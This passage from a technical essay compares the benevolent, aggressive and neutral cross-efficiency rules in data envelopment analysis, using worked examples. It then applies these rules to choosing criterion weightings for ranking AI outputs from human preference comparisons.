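A unit often has many sets of weights that give it the same best score but give its peers different scores. Liang and colleagues point out that the resulting averages depend on which set the analyst's software happens to return. In the four-unit example, A's average can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75 and C's anywhere from 0.675 to 0.875. Which of the two ranks higher depends on the weights chosen, even though what they produce stays the same.

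This also happens in Liang and colleagues' own example of five units. With the weights the ordinary program returned, unit 5 beats unit 4 by 0.559 to 0.555. Unit 4 beats unit 5 under both the aggressive rule, by 0.540 to 0.497, and the benevolent rule, by 0.710 to 0.639.

### The two rules as a second stage

Both rules use a second optimisation to choose among the equally good weights. Ruiz and Sirvent (2016), in *Ranking Decision Making Units*, trace the rules to Sexton and colleagues, while Wu, Sun and Liang (2021), in *Methods and applications of DEA cross-efficiency*, credit Doyle and Green.

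Let $\theta_d^*$ be the score that unit $d$ achieved in the first stage. The second stage considers only weights that preserve this score, and looks at the average score they give to the other $n-1$ units:

$$\max_{u,v} \;\text{ or }\; \min_{u,v}\;\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne d} \frac{u \cdot y_j}{v \cdot x_j}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad v \cdot x_d = 1, \qquad u \cdot y_d = \theta_d^*, \qquad u \cdot y_j \le v \cdot x_j \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad u, v \ge 0$$

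The benevolent rule maximises this average and the aggressive rule minimises it. Unit $d$'s score for itself is the same under both rules. The neutral rule does not use the other units' scores at this stage.

A sum of ratios with different denominators is hard to optimise, so analysts replace it with one of two linear substitutes, which the literature calls surrogates. One adds up differences instead of ratios. Under the same constraints, the analyst maximises or minimises

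$$\sum_{j \ne d} \left( u \cdot y_j - v \cdot x_j \right)$$

Each term is zero if unit $j$ scores 1 and negative if it scores less, so the benevolent rule selects the weights that bring the sum closest to zero.

The other surrogate merges all the other units into one large composite unit, with their combined inputs and outputs, and optimises its efficiency. To keep the problem linear, the analyst fixes the composite's weighted input at 1:

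$$\max_{u,v} \;\text{ or }\; \min_{u,v}\;\; u \cdot \sum_{j \ne d} y_j$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad v \cdot \sum_{j \ne d} x_j = 1, \qquad u \cdot y_d = \theta_d^* \,(v \cdot x_d), \qquad u \cdot y_j \le v \cdot x_j \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad u, v \ge 0$$

According to Appa and colleagues, Doyle and Green found the composite version to be the better substitute.

Analysts can easily run both rules. *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano, 2022) describes free software that by default computes the averages for both rules with both surrogates, along with a set that uses no secondary goal. It reports results for several projects, using a version of DEA that allows for effects of scale. With the difference surrogate, the first project's average is 0.725 under the aggressive rule and 0.748 under the benevolent rule. With the composite surrogate,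 the averages are 0.683 and 0.752. Changing the surrogate therefore shifts this project's aggressive average by 0.042, which is more than the 0.023 gap between the two rules under the difference surrogate.

### The rules applied to the four units

All four units use the same amount of input, so in this example both surrogates agree with the exact rule. The second stage simply raises or lowers the total score of the other three units. As with the corners of the compatible set, it is enough to check the two ends of a unit's range of weights. For B, they give these scores:

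| B's weights | A | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1875, 0.0625) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4375 | 1.9375 |
| (0.0625, 0.1875) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 1.8125 |

The benevolent rule gives B the weights (0.1875, 0.0625), under which C scores 1 and A scores 0.5. The aggressive rule gives B the weights (0.0625, 0.1875), which swaps those two scores.

Similar arithmetic settles the weights for A and C. D has only one set of weights, so the rule makes no difference to D's choice. Under the benevolent rule the full matrix is:

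| Weights from | A's score | B's score | C's score | D's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.0625, 0.1875) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| B: (0.1875, 0.0625) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| C: (0.1875, 0.0625) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| D: (0.1875, 0.0625) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| **Average** | **0.625** | **1** | **0.875** | **0.406** |

Under the aggressive rule it is:

| Weights from | A's score | B's score | C's score | D's score |
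|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B: (0.0625, 0.1875) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| C: (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D: (0.1875, 0.0625) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| **Average** | **0.675** | **0.9** | **0.675** | **0.338** |

B comes first and D last under both rules. C is clearly ahead of A under the benevolent rule but ties with A under the aggressive one.

A's average is higher under the aggressive rule. That rule picks the weights that minimise the other units' total score, but those weights can still raise the score of one of them. B's aggressive weights lower the scores of C and D but double A's, and this gain outweighs what A loses under C's weights.

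A and C score differently under the benevolent rule because of D, even though swapping the two outputs turns A into C. Under any weights available to B, the scores of A and C add up to 1.5, so B's second stage depends only on D. D makes more of the first output than the second, so weights that raise D's score also raise C's.

If D made (1, 2) instead of (2, 1), the benevolent rule would give both B and D the weights (0.0625, 0.1875). The averages of A and C would swap, to 0.875 for A and 0.625 for C, while D would still be last with 0.406. A change in the weakest unit would therefore reverse the order of two much stronger ones. Under the aggressive rule, B's weights would also switch, but A and C would remain tied at 0.675.

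The maverick index has the same problem. With the original D, the benevolent averages give A an index of 0.60 and C an index of 0.14. With the other version of D, the two values would swap, so an analyst might conclude that A depends on eccentric weights and C does not, or the reverse, depending on which D was included.

Ruiz and Sirvent discuss a similar weakness called rank reversal, in which adding a unit changes the order of the existing units. They note that other ranking methods share it and cite researchers who think it may be normal. They advise reading a unit's rank as its position relative to the particular units in the sample. That is reasonable for a league table of schools, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether A is better than C.

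Kitahara and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Enhancing Top Efficiency by Minimizing Second-Best Scores*, propose a rule related to the aggressive one. A unit with a score of 1 uses the weights that minimise the highest score among its peers, instead of their average score. For B these weights are (0.125, 0.125), which give A and C 0.75 each. D scores 0.375 with either version of its outputs, so it is never the highest-scoring peer and doesn't affect B's choice of weights.

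Kitahara and Tsuchiya prove that this is the same problem as in super-efficiency, an established method that leaves a unit out of the group it is measured against. In the example, an equal mix of A and C makes 3 of each output from the same input, which is 75% of what B makes.

### Cooperative and competitive settings

The choice between the two rules usually depends on the relationship between the units. The benevolent rule suits units that cooperate, since each gives the others as much credit as it can without lowering its own score. The aggressive rule suits rivals. Doyle and Green wrote that in an aggressive world it isn't enough to praise yourself, and "you must talk the others down too, but without being inconsistent". To be consistent, a unit has to apply one set of weights to all its peers.

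Competition is common where people use DEA. Liang and colleagues mention candidates in an election, Olympic teams, and research proposals that compete for the same funds. Bank branches also compete indirectly, because head office may close or merge the worst performers.

But competitive settings don't necessarily call for the aggressive rule. Liang and colleagues describe their method for competing units as a generalised form of the benevolent approach. Each unit maximises its own score, provided another unit's score doesn't fall below its current average, and the calculation repeats until the averages settle. They prove that the method reaches the same final scores from any starting averages, including aggressive and benevolent ones. In their five-unit example, unit 1 scores 0.638 by this method, 0.447 under the aggressive rule and 0.585 under the benevolent one.

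According to Ruiz and Sirvent, another 2008 paper by Liang and co-workers departs even more directly from the simple pairing. It recommends a goal equivalent to the benevolent rule with the difference surrogate for units in full competition, such as members of a supply chain that look after only their own interests. For bank branches under one head office, it recommends making the largest shortfall as small as possible, so that the weakest branches have less to improve.

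Part of the disagreement may arise because "competitive" can describe either how the units would judge one another or the situation in which an outsider judges them. A rival might well choose hostile weights, but an official dividing a budget among rivals has no obvious reason to do the same, and may care more about a result that all of them can accept. Appa and colleagues cite arguments for both rules from earlier work on ranking research projects. They object that the two labels make the analysis seem to offer guidance while leaving the choice to the analyst.

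### Wrong choices, new ties and zero weights

Appa and colleagues also show that the surrogates can pick the wrong weights even when the analyst has chosen a rule. In their example, ten units each produce 1 of a single output from two inputs. Unit 1 can score 1 with either of two extreme sets of weights. Both sets give the output a weight of 6. Set 1 gives the first input a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, while set 2 reverses these input weights.

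| Unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Score under set 1 | Score under set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 7 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **Average of units 2 to 10** | | | **0.601** | **0.566** |
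| **Composite of units 2 to 10** | 36 | 39 | **0.474** | **0.486** |

Under the aggressive rule, unit 1 should use set 2, which gives its peers the lower average. The composite surrogate selects set 1 instead, because the composite unit scores lower there. The two measures differ because the composite counts each unit in proportion to its weighted input. Units 7 and 9, which use a lot of input, make up 43% of the composite under set 1 but only two ninths of the plain average. The difference surrogate also wrongly selects set 1 on these data.

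Appa and colleagues compare only the two extreme sets, but the average of ratios is lowest slightly inside the range, at input weights of about 1.9 and 1.1. It is only about 0.0005 lower there than under set 2, so their criticism of the surrogate still holds. However, because the lowest average can fall inside the range, listing every extreme set, which they suggest as a way to solve the exact problem, won't always find the exact aggressive weights.

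The second stage can also end in another tie. Without units 9 and 10, the composite scores 0.5 under both sets, so the surrogate doesn't distinguish between them. The peers' averages still differ, at 0.627 under set 1 and 0.592 under set 2. (These values are calculated from the paper's data; the printed values contain an error that doesn't affect the conclusion.) An analyst using the surrogate would again have to use whichever set the software returned, which is the problem the second stage was supposed to solve.

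The exact rule can also produce ties. Without D in the four-unit example, A and C would be B's only peers, and their total would be 1.5 under every set of weights B could use, so neither rule could choose B's weights.

Another objection, made by Appa and colleagues, is that aggressive units tend to choose zero weights, because a specialist can lower its peers' scores most by counting only what it does best. In the four-unit example, the aggressive rule gives A the weights (0, 0.2) and C the weights (0.2, 0), so each ignores the output that it makes little of. A's weights give C and D the same score of 0.2, although C makes two and a half times as much of the first output as D and the same amount of the second. Under the benevolent rule, no unit in the example has a zero weight.

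The aggressive rule undermines one of the main reasons for using cross-efficiency, which is to reduce the influence of unrealistic weights. Averaging over several units dilutes an extreme set of weights, but the aggressive rule picks extreme sets whenever a specialist unit has several that fit equally well.

Zero weights are also common before any secondary goal is applied. Kitahara and Tsuchiya applied ordinary DEA to 21 Japanese banks, with interest and non-interest expenses as inputs and interest and non-interest income as outputs. Seven banks scored 1, and five of these had at least one zero weight. Japan Post Bank had positive weights only on non-interest expenses and interest income. Minimising the best peer's score doesn't always remove zero weights. In the four-unit example, it also gives A the weights (0, 0.2).

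A zero weight can hide waste. A unit making (0.5, 5) would score 1 under A's aggressive weights, although A makes twice as much of the first output and as much of the second from the same input. Charnes and colleagues therefore call a unit efficient only if it scores 1 and has no slack, meaning it cannot raise an output or cut an input without worsening another output or input.

Doyle and Green later described a version in which a unit may use different weights for each peer. Under the aggressive rule, B could then give A and C their lowest available scores, both 0.5. This treats the mirror-image units equally and avoids surrogates and second-stage ties. Appa and colleagues acknowledge those advantages but object that scoring each peer by a different standard is inconsistent, as Doyle and Green's own earlier condition implies.

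Appa and colleagues propose dropping the second stage instead. They find all the extreme sets of weights that define the frontier, the boundary formed by the efficient units, and score every unit under each set. A unit's final score is the average of these scores. The four-unit example has four such sets: (0, 0.2), (0.0625, 0.1875), (0.1875, 0.0625) and (0.2, 0). The final scores are 0.675 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.675 for C and 0.338 for D.

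These equal the aggressive averages only because the aggressive rule happens to assign each of the four sets to a different unit. Changing D to (1, 2) wouldn't affect the scores of A, B or C, since D isn't on the frontier.

This method still includes the zero-weight sets unless the analyst removes them. Removing them from the four-unit example raises the scores of A and C to 0.75 and B's to 1. In Appa and colleagues' illustration, which has fifteen units and six sets of weights, removing the two zero-weight sets lowers units 1 and 7 from perfect scores to about 0.93, each measured by its own best remaining weights. The two units also swap places in the ranking, with unit 1 moving from seventh to sixth.

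To help decide which sets of weights are unrealistic, Appa and colleagues suggest comparing the units' average score under each one. Two of their six sets put very little, but not zero, weight on one of the inputs. The average score is 0.71 under the first, among the highest of the six, and 0.54 under the second. They take this as evidence against the second set but not the first, because many units in the sample do well under the first. This test defines realistic weights partly by what most units do well, so it may be a poor guide if most of them neglect something important.

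Finding every set also takes more computation as the numbers of inputs, outputs and units grow. Appa and colleagues reduce the work by first identifying the efficient units and using only those to find the weights. Their software finished in reasonable time with up to 50 efficient units and 10 inputs and outputs in total. They used the approach on more than 2,500 English schools, with six inputs and two outputs.

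## The neutral rule and the meaning of peer scores

### Balancing a unit's own outputs

Wang and Chin (2010), in *A neutral DEA model for cross-efficiency evaluation and its extension*, proposed a neutral rule so that analysts don't have to choose between the benevolent and aggressive rules. It keeps the unit's own score fixed and makes the smallest contribution from any output to that score as large as possible, without using peers' scores. An output's contribution is its weight times its quantity.

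If $u_r$ is the weight on output $r$ and $y_{rd}$ is the amount of it that unit $d$ makes, the program is

$$\max_{u,v,\delta}\; \delta$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad v \cdot x_d = 1, \qquad u \cdot y_d = \theta_d^*, \qquad u \cdot y_j \le v \cdot x_j \;\text{ for every } j,$$

$$u_r\, y_{rd} \ge \delta \;\text{ for every output } r, \qquad u, v, \delta \ge 0$$

An output with a weight of zero contributes nothing, so $\delta$ is zero. The program therefore avoids zero output weights whenever some set of weights preserves the unit's score and gives positive weight to everything it makes. If no such set exists, at least one weight stays at zero. For example, the wasteful unit from the previous section, which makes (0.5, 5), can score 1 only with the weights (0, 0.2), so the first output's weight stays at zero under the neutral rule. The rule also can't choose among weightings for a unit that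 makes none of some output, because that output's contribution is zero under any weights.

The neutral rule's objective doesn't include inputs. When there is only one output, it contributes the whole score whatever the input weights are, so the rule leaves every tie unresolved, as Nasseri and Kiaei (2018) point out in *Allocation of Weights Using Simultaneous Optimization of Inputs and Outputs Contribution*. In Appa and colleagues' example of ten units with one output and two inputs, the rule would therefore give no reason to prefer either of unit 1's two extreme sets of weights.

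In the four-unit example, B's two contributions always add up to 1. The smaller one is largest when both are 0.5, so B's weights are (0.125, 0.125). A can't balance its outputs without lowering its score. The most it can get from the first output is 0.0625, with the weights (0.0625, 0.1875). C's weights mirror A's, and only one set of weights is possible for D.

| Weights from | A's score | B's score | C's score | D's score |
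|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.0625, 0.1875) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| B: (0.125, 0.125) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| C: (0.1875, 0.0625) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| D: (0.1875, 0.0625) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| **Average** | **0.688** | **1** | **0.813** | **0.391** |

The order is B, C, A, D, as under the benevolent rule, but C's lead over A is half as large. Under the aggressive rule A and C tie.

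D no longer affects B's weights, but it still determines whether A or C ranks higher. A scores 0.5 more than C under A's weights, 0.5 less under C's, and the same under B's, so D's weights break the tie. If D made (1, 2) instead of (2, 1), A and C would swap averages.

Peers also affect the weights because their scores are capped. Suppose A improved and made (2, 7). The weights (0.125, 0.125) would then give A a score of 1.125, which exceeds the cap. B would have to use (0.15, 0.1), counting the second output less because A had become better at it, although B hadn't changed.

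The three rules can disagree more on real data. Nasseri and Kiaei compare them on seven university departments. The inputs are staff numbers and two salary bills, and the outputs are undergraduates, postgraduates and research papers. Six of the seven departments score 1 in ordinary DEA. The table gives each department's average peer score, with its rank in brackets.

| Department | Aggressive | Benevolent | Neutral |
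|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 (2) | 0.944 (2) | 0.850 (3) |
| 2 | 0.719 (4) | 0.933 (3) | 0.861 (2) |
| 3 | 0.767 (3) | 0.795 (6) | 0.796 (5) |
| 4 | 0.390 (7) | 0.579 (7) | 0.524 (7) |
| 5 | 0.658 (5) | 0.910 (4) | 0.826 (4) |
| 6 | 0.842 (1) | 0.993 (1) | 0.945 (1) |
| 7 | 0.526 (6) | 0.896 (5) | 0.768 (6) |

The three rules rank the same departments best and worst, but they differ on most of the others. The neutral rule's results can also fall outside the range of the other two. It ranks department 2 higher than either of them does, and department 1 lower. Department 3's neutral score is slightly higher than even its benevolent score.

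### Other rules that judge the weights themselves

Wang and co-workers later extended the neutral rule to inputs. The extended program maximises $\alpha\delta + \beta\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest contribution of any input to the unit's weighted input, and the analyst picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to 1. In Appa and colleagues' example, this would give unit 1's two inputs equal weight.

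Nasseri and Kiaei object that an efficient unit should reduce the contribution of each input, whereas this program raises the smallest one. But the inputs' contributions always add up to 1, so no weights can reduce all of them. The program can only make them more equal or less equal. Nasseri and Kiaei's alternative subtracts $\gamma$ from the objective. As printed, the subtraction has no effect, because the program can set $\gamma$ to zero.

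Ruiz and Sirvent describe another approach, which they developed with Ramón. Rather than rely on averaging to dilute unreasonable weights, the three argue for not using such weights in the first place. Their rule picks the "least dissimilar" weights by maximising a ratio $\varphi$:

$$\max\; \varphi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_i v_i \ge \varphi \max_i v_i, \qquad \min_r u_r \ge \varphi \max_r u_r$$

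along with the usual conditions that preserve the unit's score and cap its peers' scores at 1. A value of 1 means that all the input weights are equal and all the output weights are equal.

Some units can reach their best score only by ignoring something. The rule lowers these units' scores by requiring their weights to be at least as even as the least even weights in the rest of the sample. In the four-unit example, B reaches a ratio of 1 and the others reach one third. If the wasteful unit making (0.5, 5) joined them, its weights would also need a ratio of at least one third. Its score would fall from 1 to 0.97, which would reveal waste that the neutral rule misses.

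For the original four units, the least dissimilar weights are the same as the neutral ones, but this agreement depends on the units of measurement. If the analyst counted the first output in units half the size, B would make (8, 4), and the two rules would no longer agree. The least dissimilar weights would change, and A's average would fall from 0.688 to 0.646. Wang and Chin's rule compares contributions, which don't change with the units of measurement. Analysts can rescale the data first, but they then have to choose a scale.

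A second method by Ramón, Ruiz and Sirvent leaves out the weights of inefficient units that can't avoid zeros and makes the remaining units' weights as similar to one another as possible. In the four-unit example, C and D have the same weights, so giving B those weights too minimizes the total distance between its weights and those of A, C and D. The resulting averages are exactly the benevolent ones, although this method chooses weights without regard to whether peers' scores are high or low.

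### Whether "neutral" means impartial

A rule can ignore peers' scores and still be partial about what matters. The neutral rule treats a score as more reasonable when every output contributes a similar share of it. If a school is scored on arithmetic and treading water, the rule would choose weights that bring each subject's share as close to half as the school's best score allows. Someone who thinks arithmetic matters more would call that a bias.

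Equal contributions don't mean equal weights. If an organisation produces twice as much of one output as of another, their contributions are equal only when each unit of the second output has twice the weight. The relative value of the outputs then depends on how much of each the organisation happens to produce.

Liu, Wang and Chang (2017), in *A Revised Model of the Neutral DEA Model and Its Extension*, also say that the rule isn't purely neutral, but their reason is that it doesn't make each output's contribution as large as it could be. They propose a revision. No rule could maximize both contributions for a unit like B, because either one can reach 0.75 only if the other falls to 0.25.

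*Gap Minimization for Peer-Evaluation in DEA Cross-Efficiency* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) uses "neutral" for a different method. It mixes the scores from modified versions of the aggressive and benevolent rules, giving more influence to whichever is closer to the unit's own best score. A peer's weights can never give a unit more than that best score, so the closer score is always the higher one. When averaging over peers, the method gives more influence to those whose weights produce scores closer to the unit's best, and none to the peer whose weights produce the lowest score.

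Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 airlines. The seven that score 1 in ordinary DEA took the top seven places, whereas the usual aggressive and benevolent rules each put an airline with a DEA score of 0.958 among the top seven. They count this as an advantage, but a method that discounts critical peers moves every unit back towards its self-assessment, which cross-efficiency was supposed to correct.

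### What an average of peer scores measures

All these rules assume that the final averages mean something. Førsund (2015), an economist at the University of Oslo, doubts this in *Economic Perspectives on DEA*. He starts from the idea that a unit's efficiency is its distance from the frontier. DEA measures this distance by calculating how far the unit could shrink its inputs and still make the same outputs. Once the analyst has found the frontier, the calculation no longer uses peer scores.

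The weights in DEA are shadow prices. D's weights of 0.1875 and 0.0625 mean that a small increase in its first output would raise its score three times as much as the same increase in its second. These weights depend on D's position relative to the frontier. Averaging A's scores under the weights of A, B, C and D therefore combines prices from four separate problems. Førsund sees no economic meaning in this average, and adds that a secondary goal doesn't help, because it makes the numbers unique without explaining why anyone should want them.

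He also objects to the field's habit of describing units as choosing weights, flattering their peers or playing games against them. The analyst does all the choosing, and terms such as "aggressive" hide this. He says that whether averaging removes unrealistic weights is an empirical question that nobody has settled in general. Zero weights may simply show that the data vary too little to reveal how one output trades off against another.

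A later article, *New Indication Cross-Efficiency* (Førsund, 2018), concludes that no strict formal analysis shows that the averages rank efficiency unambiguously or eliminate unrealistic weights. This conclusion concerns production with well-defined inputs and outputs.

Førsund's earlier paper points to other ways of ranking efficient units, such as counting how often each serves as a benchmark for inefficient units. In the four-unit example, the only inefficient unit is D, whose benchmarks are B and C, so C ranks ahead of A. If D made (1, 2) instead, its benchmarks would be A and B, and A would rank ahead of C. This method therefore depends on the weakest unit, as the benevolent and neutral averages do.

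Olesen (2018), in *Cross Efficiency Analysis and Extended Facets*, replied to Førsund and defended the individual scores. He interprets them using extended facets, which continue the flat faces of the frontier beyond the units that define them. D's weights, for example, describe the line through B and C. A scores 0.5 under those weights, so it would have to double both outputs, to (2, 10), to reach the extension of that line. The sample contains no evidence that this much output is possible. Olesen still agrees with Førsund that averages of these scores are very hard to interpret.

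*Economic cross-efficiency* (Aparicio and Zofío, 2021) interprets both by treating a peer's weights as if they were market prices. A unit's peer score then equals its cost efficiency, which is the lowest possible cost of making its outputs divided by what it actually spends, both at those prices. This holds if the technology is homothetic, meaning roughly that the cheapest mix of inputs doesn't depend on how much the unit produces. Economists often assume this. The final average is then the unit's mean cost efficiency across all its peers' prices.

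That answers the complaint that the average has no meaning, but it doesn't explain why each peer's price list should count equally. If an analyst added ten more units like D, their prices would dominate the average even though the market had not changed.

In the four-unit example, all the units use the same amount of input, so averaging a unit's scores gives the same result as scoring it once with the average weights. The average neutral weights are about (0.141, 0.109), which give A its 0.688 and C its 0.813. This equivalence generally fails when units use different inputs, because each peer's weights also change the divisor. Weighted scores of AI outputs involve no such division, so averaging an output's scores over several weightings is always the same as scoring it with the average weighting. This at least makes clear which weighting the developer has to justify.

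### Peer appraisal as a vote

Defenders of cross-efficiency can reply that it was always more than a measurement. Doyle and Green took a democratic view, in which each unit's weights express its opinion about what is important and the average combines these opinions into a decision.

*The appreciative democratic voice of DEA* (2014) applies this idea to bonus points for professors. One model lets the professors evaluate themselves, a second has them evaluate one another, and a third turns the results into ratings. The dean first allocated points by judgment, then revised them after seeing the models' results. The procedure can therefore influence a decision-maker, but this case doesn't show that the revised bonuses were fairer.

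*Preference voting and project ranking using DEA and cross-evaluation* (Green, Doyle and Cook, 1996) discusses literal voting, in elections where voters rank the candidates. Each candidate can supposedly choose how much a first or second place counts, as long as a first place counts for more. Green and colleagues argue that this freedom is essentially illusory when the method is also set to separate the candidates as much as possible. Their argument supports Førsund's point about who really chooses, although they favour cross-evaluation.

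Some arguments for peer appraisal mix the two views. Wu and colleagues write that a unit that all the others jointly rate as the most efficient is truly the best. In the example, every set of weights chosen under the neutral rule gives B the top score, sometimes tied. But the aggressive rule gives C the weights (0.2, 0), under which C scores 1 and B scores 0.8. C's own score is just as high under these weights as under the neutral ones, so B's unanimous top rating came from the secondary goal.

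The two views also disagree about whether D should affect the order of A and C. If the averages measure efficiency, a change in D should not reverse that order. If the averages are votes, A and C each vote for themselves, B has no preference between them, and D casts the deciding vote, which is fine as long as D is entitled to vote.

On the measurement view, a developer ranking AI outputs needs something to measure, such as how much people value each output. A weighting is then good if it is close to people's own, and neither the total score it gives to the other outputs nor an even balance between criteria is evidence that it is. On the voting view, the developer needs voters. Professors have a stake in how their department shares out bonuses, but an AI output has no stake and no opinion about how much caution should count. The people who made the comparisons are much better candidates,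 and combining their weightings would be a vote in the ordinary sense.

Either way, a developer could still use the second-stage optimisation as a repeatable method for choosing among weightings that fit equally well. The benevolent and aggressive versions carry over easily, because they need only a pool of outputs and a set of weightings. The neutral rule also needs one particular unit whose contributions it can balance, and human comparisons don't identify such an output. The nearest substitute is a central rule, which picks a weighting from the middle of the compatible set. It can choose different weights from the neutral rule, as it would for A, whose neutral weights are at one end of its range.

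## The three rules applied to human preference data

### Translating the benevolent and aggressive rules

An efficiency analyst chooses among sets of weights that all give one unit its best possible score, repeats the choice for every unit, and averages the resulting scores. A developer with preference data needs only one weighting, and so chooses once among those compatible with the data.

If $C$ is the compatible set and $S$ is the list of outputs whose scores count, the translated benevolent rule solves

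$$\max_{w \in C}\; \sum_{x \in S} U(x)$$

and the translated aggressive rule solves

$$\min_{w \in C}\; \sum_{x \in S} U(x)$$

AI outputs have no inputs to divide by, so the total is a plain sum that a computer can optimise exactly, without the surrogates that picked the wrong weights in Appa and colleagues' example of ten units. The developer also doesn't need to cap peers' scores, because no weighted score can exceed 1 when the weights add up to 1 and no criterion score is higher than 1.

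However, the developer no longer averages across weightings. Like one output's lead over another, the total is highest and lowest at corners of the compatible set, so each rule returns an extreme weighting, or leaves the choice open if several corners tie. When a rule returns a single weighting, that weighting alone determines the whole ranking.

The developer also has to decide which outputs belong in $S$. It could contain the labelled outputs, which people have already compared. In the running example these are P, Q and R, and neither rule can choose between weightings because the three outputs' scores add up to 1.7 on every criterion, so their weighted total is 1.7 whatever the weights are.

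Alternatively, $S$ could be the pool, which here consists of X, Y and Z. Their scores add up to 1.9 on correctness and 1.4 on each of the other two criteria, so

$$U(X) + U(Y) + U(Z) = 1.9w_1 + 1.4w_2 + 1.4w_3 = 1.4 + 0.5w_1$$

The total rises with the weight on correctness. The benevolent rule picks (1, 0, 0), which gives a total of 1.9 and ranks X first. The aggressive rule picks the smallest weight on correctness that the comparisons allow, which makes the weights equal. This gives a total of 1.57 and ranks Y first.

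Summing over labelled outputs keeps the weighting fixed once the comparisons are collected, which is an advantage. But the benevolent rule then raises the scores of outputs that people rejected along with those they preferred, which is strange for a reward. Summing over the pool lets the weighting change with every prompt. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot's answers to one question might be ranked on correctness alone, and its answers to the next on all three criteria equally, although nobody's preferences had changed. Even adding one output to the pool can change the weighting.

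### Sensitivity to marking and noise

The leniency or severity suggested by a rule's name matters only if the developer compares scores with a fixed pass mark. For example, a developer who keeps outputs scoring at least 0.5 would keep X, Y and Z under the benevolent weighting but drop X under the aggressive one.

In a ranking, the weights under these rules depend on the pool's average score on each criterion. As far as the comparisons allow, the benevolent rule moves weight towards the criteria on which the pool scores high, and the aggressive rule towards those on which it scores low. These averages depend on how the judge marks. The meaning of a clarity score of zero varies with the rubric and the model or person applying it, whereas an output of zero in efficiency analysis always means that the unit produced nothing.

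Suppose a stricter judge gives every output 0.2 less for correctness. The gaps between outputs stay the same, so the same weightings fit the comparisons, and each weighting still ranks the outputs in the same order. But the pool's correctness scores now add up to 1.3, and the total becomes $1.4 - 0.1w_1$. The two rules swap choices, so the benevolent rule now picks equal weights and ranks Y first, while the aggressive rule picks (1, 0, 0) and ranks X first.

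This seems a more basic problem than whether to be kind or harsh. The stricter marking carries no information about what people value, yet it reverses the result of both rules.

Another difficulty is that noisy comparisons can leave only one best-fitting weighting, so the rules have nothing to choose from. A developer could let the rules choose among all weightings that fit nearly as well. Both rules would then return a weighting that fits as badly as the developer allows, because optimizing a goal of this kind always leads to the edge of the permitted region.

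In the earlier case of 20 people who compared each pair, the best-fitting weighting ranked Y first. If the developer accepts any weighting with a geometric mean probability of at least 57.5%, slightly below the best fit's, the benevolent rule picks about (0.57, 0.25, 0.18), which ranks X first. With a threshold close enough to the best fit's probability, the rule would pick a weighting that ranks Y first, so the winner depends on a threshold that the developer chose for convenience.

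### No single neutral rule

Preference data contain no unit whose contributions the neutral rule could balance, so a developer has to decide which part of the idea behind the rule to keep.

One option is to ignore quantities and make the smallest weight as large as possible. In the example, this gives equal weights, as maximum entropy does, and Y ranks first. The result matches that of the aggressive rule only because of the original marking. With the stricter marks for correctness, this option would still give equal weights, but they would match the benevolent rule instead.

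A developer who wants to balance contributions has to pick a reference output. Balancing the contributions to X's score as far as the comparisons allow gives equal weights again. Balancing Y's gives about (0.41, 0.18, 0.41), because Y scores 0.9 on clarity, so clarity needs little weight to contribute its share. These weights rank Z first. Balancing Z's gives about (0.42, 0.42, 0.16) and ranks Y first. The reference output doesn't win in any of the three cases, because balancing takes weight away from whatever it does best. People's comparisons give no reason to choose one reference output over another.

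The remaining aim is to avoid favouring any side. A central rule is meant to do this without using the pool's scores, but "central" also has several definitions.

### Three centres of the compatible set

The centroid is the average of all compatible weightings, each counted equally. In the running example, a line from (1, 0, 0) to equal weights cuts the compatible set into two triangles of the same size. A triangle's centroid is the average of its corners, which gives (0.611, 0.278, 0.111) for one and (0.611, 0.111, 0.278) for the other. The centroid of the whole set is the average of these two points, (0.611, 0.194, 0.194). The exact calculation becomes hard with many criteria, so analysts usually average a large random sample of compatible weightings instead.

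The analytic centre is the point with the largest product of distances to the boundaries, a definition used in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026). The product falls to zero if any one distance does, so this centre can't lie on an edge. In the example, the distances are proportional to the amounts by which a weighting satisfies the four conditions, and the problem is

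$$\max_{w}\; (w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_3)\,w_2\,w_3$$

Clarity and caution play the same role here, so each has weight $t$, and correctness has $1 - 2t$. The product becomes $(1-3t)^2t^2$, which is largest at $t = 1/6$. The analytic centre is therefore (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

The Chebyshev centre is the weighting at the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set, which puts it as far as possible from the nearest edge. For three criteria the set is flat, so the ball is a circle, centred at (0.577, 0.211, 0.211).

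| Rule | Weighting | X | Y | Z | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, over the pool | (1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | X |
| Aggressive, over the pool | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.53 | Y |
| Largest smallest weight | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.53 | Y |
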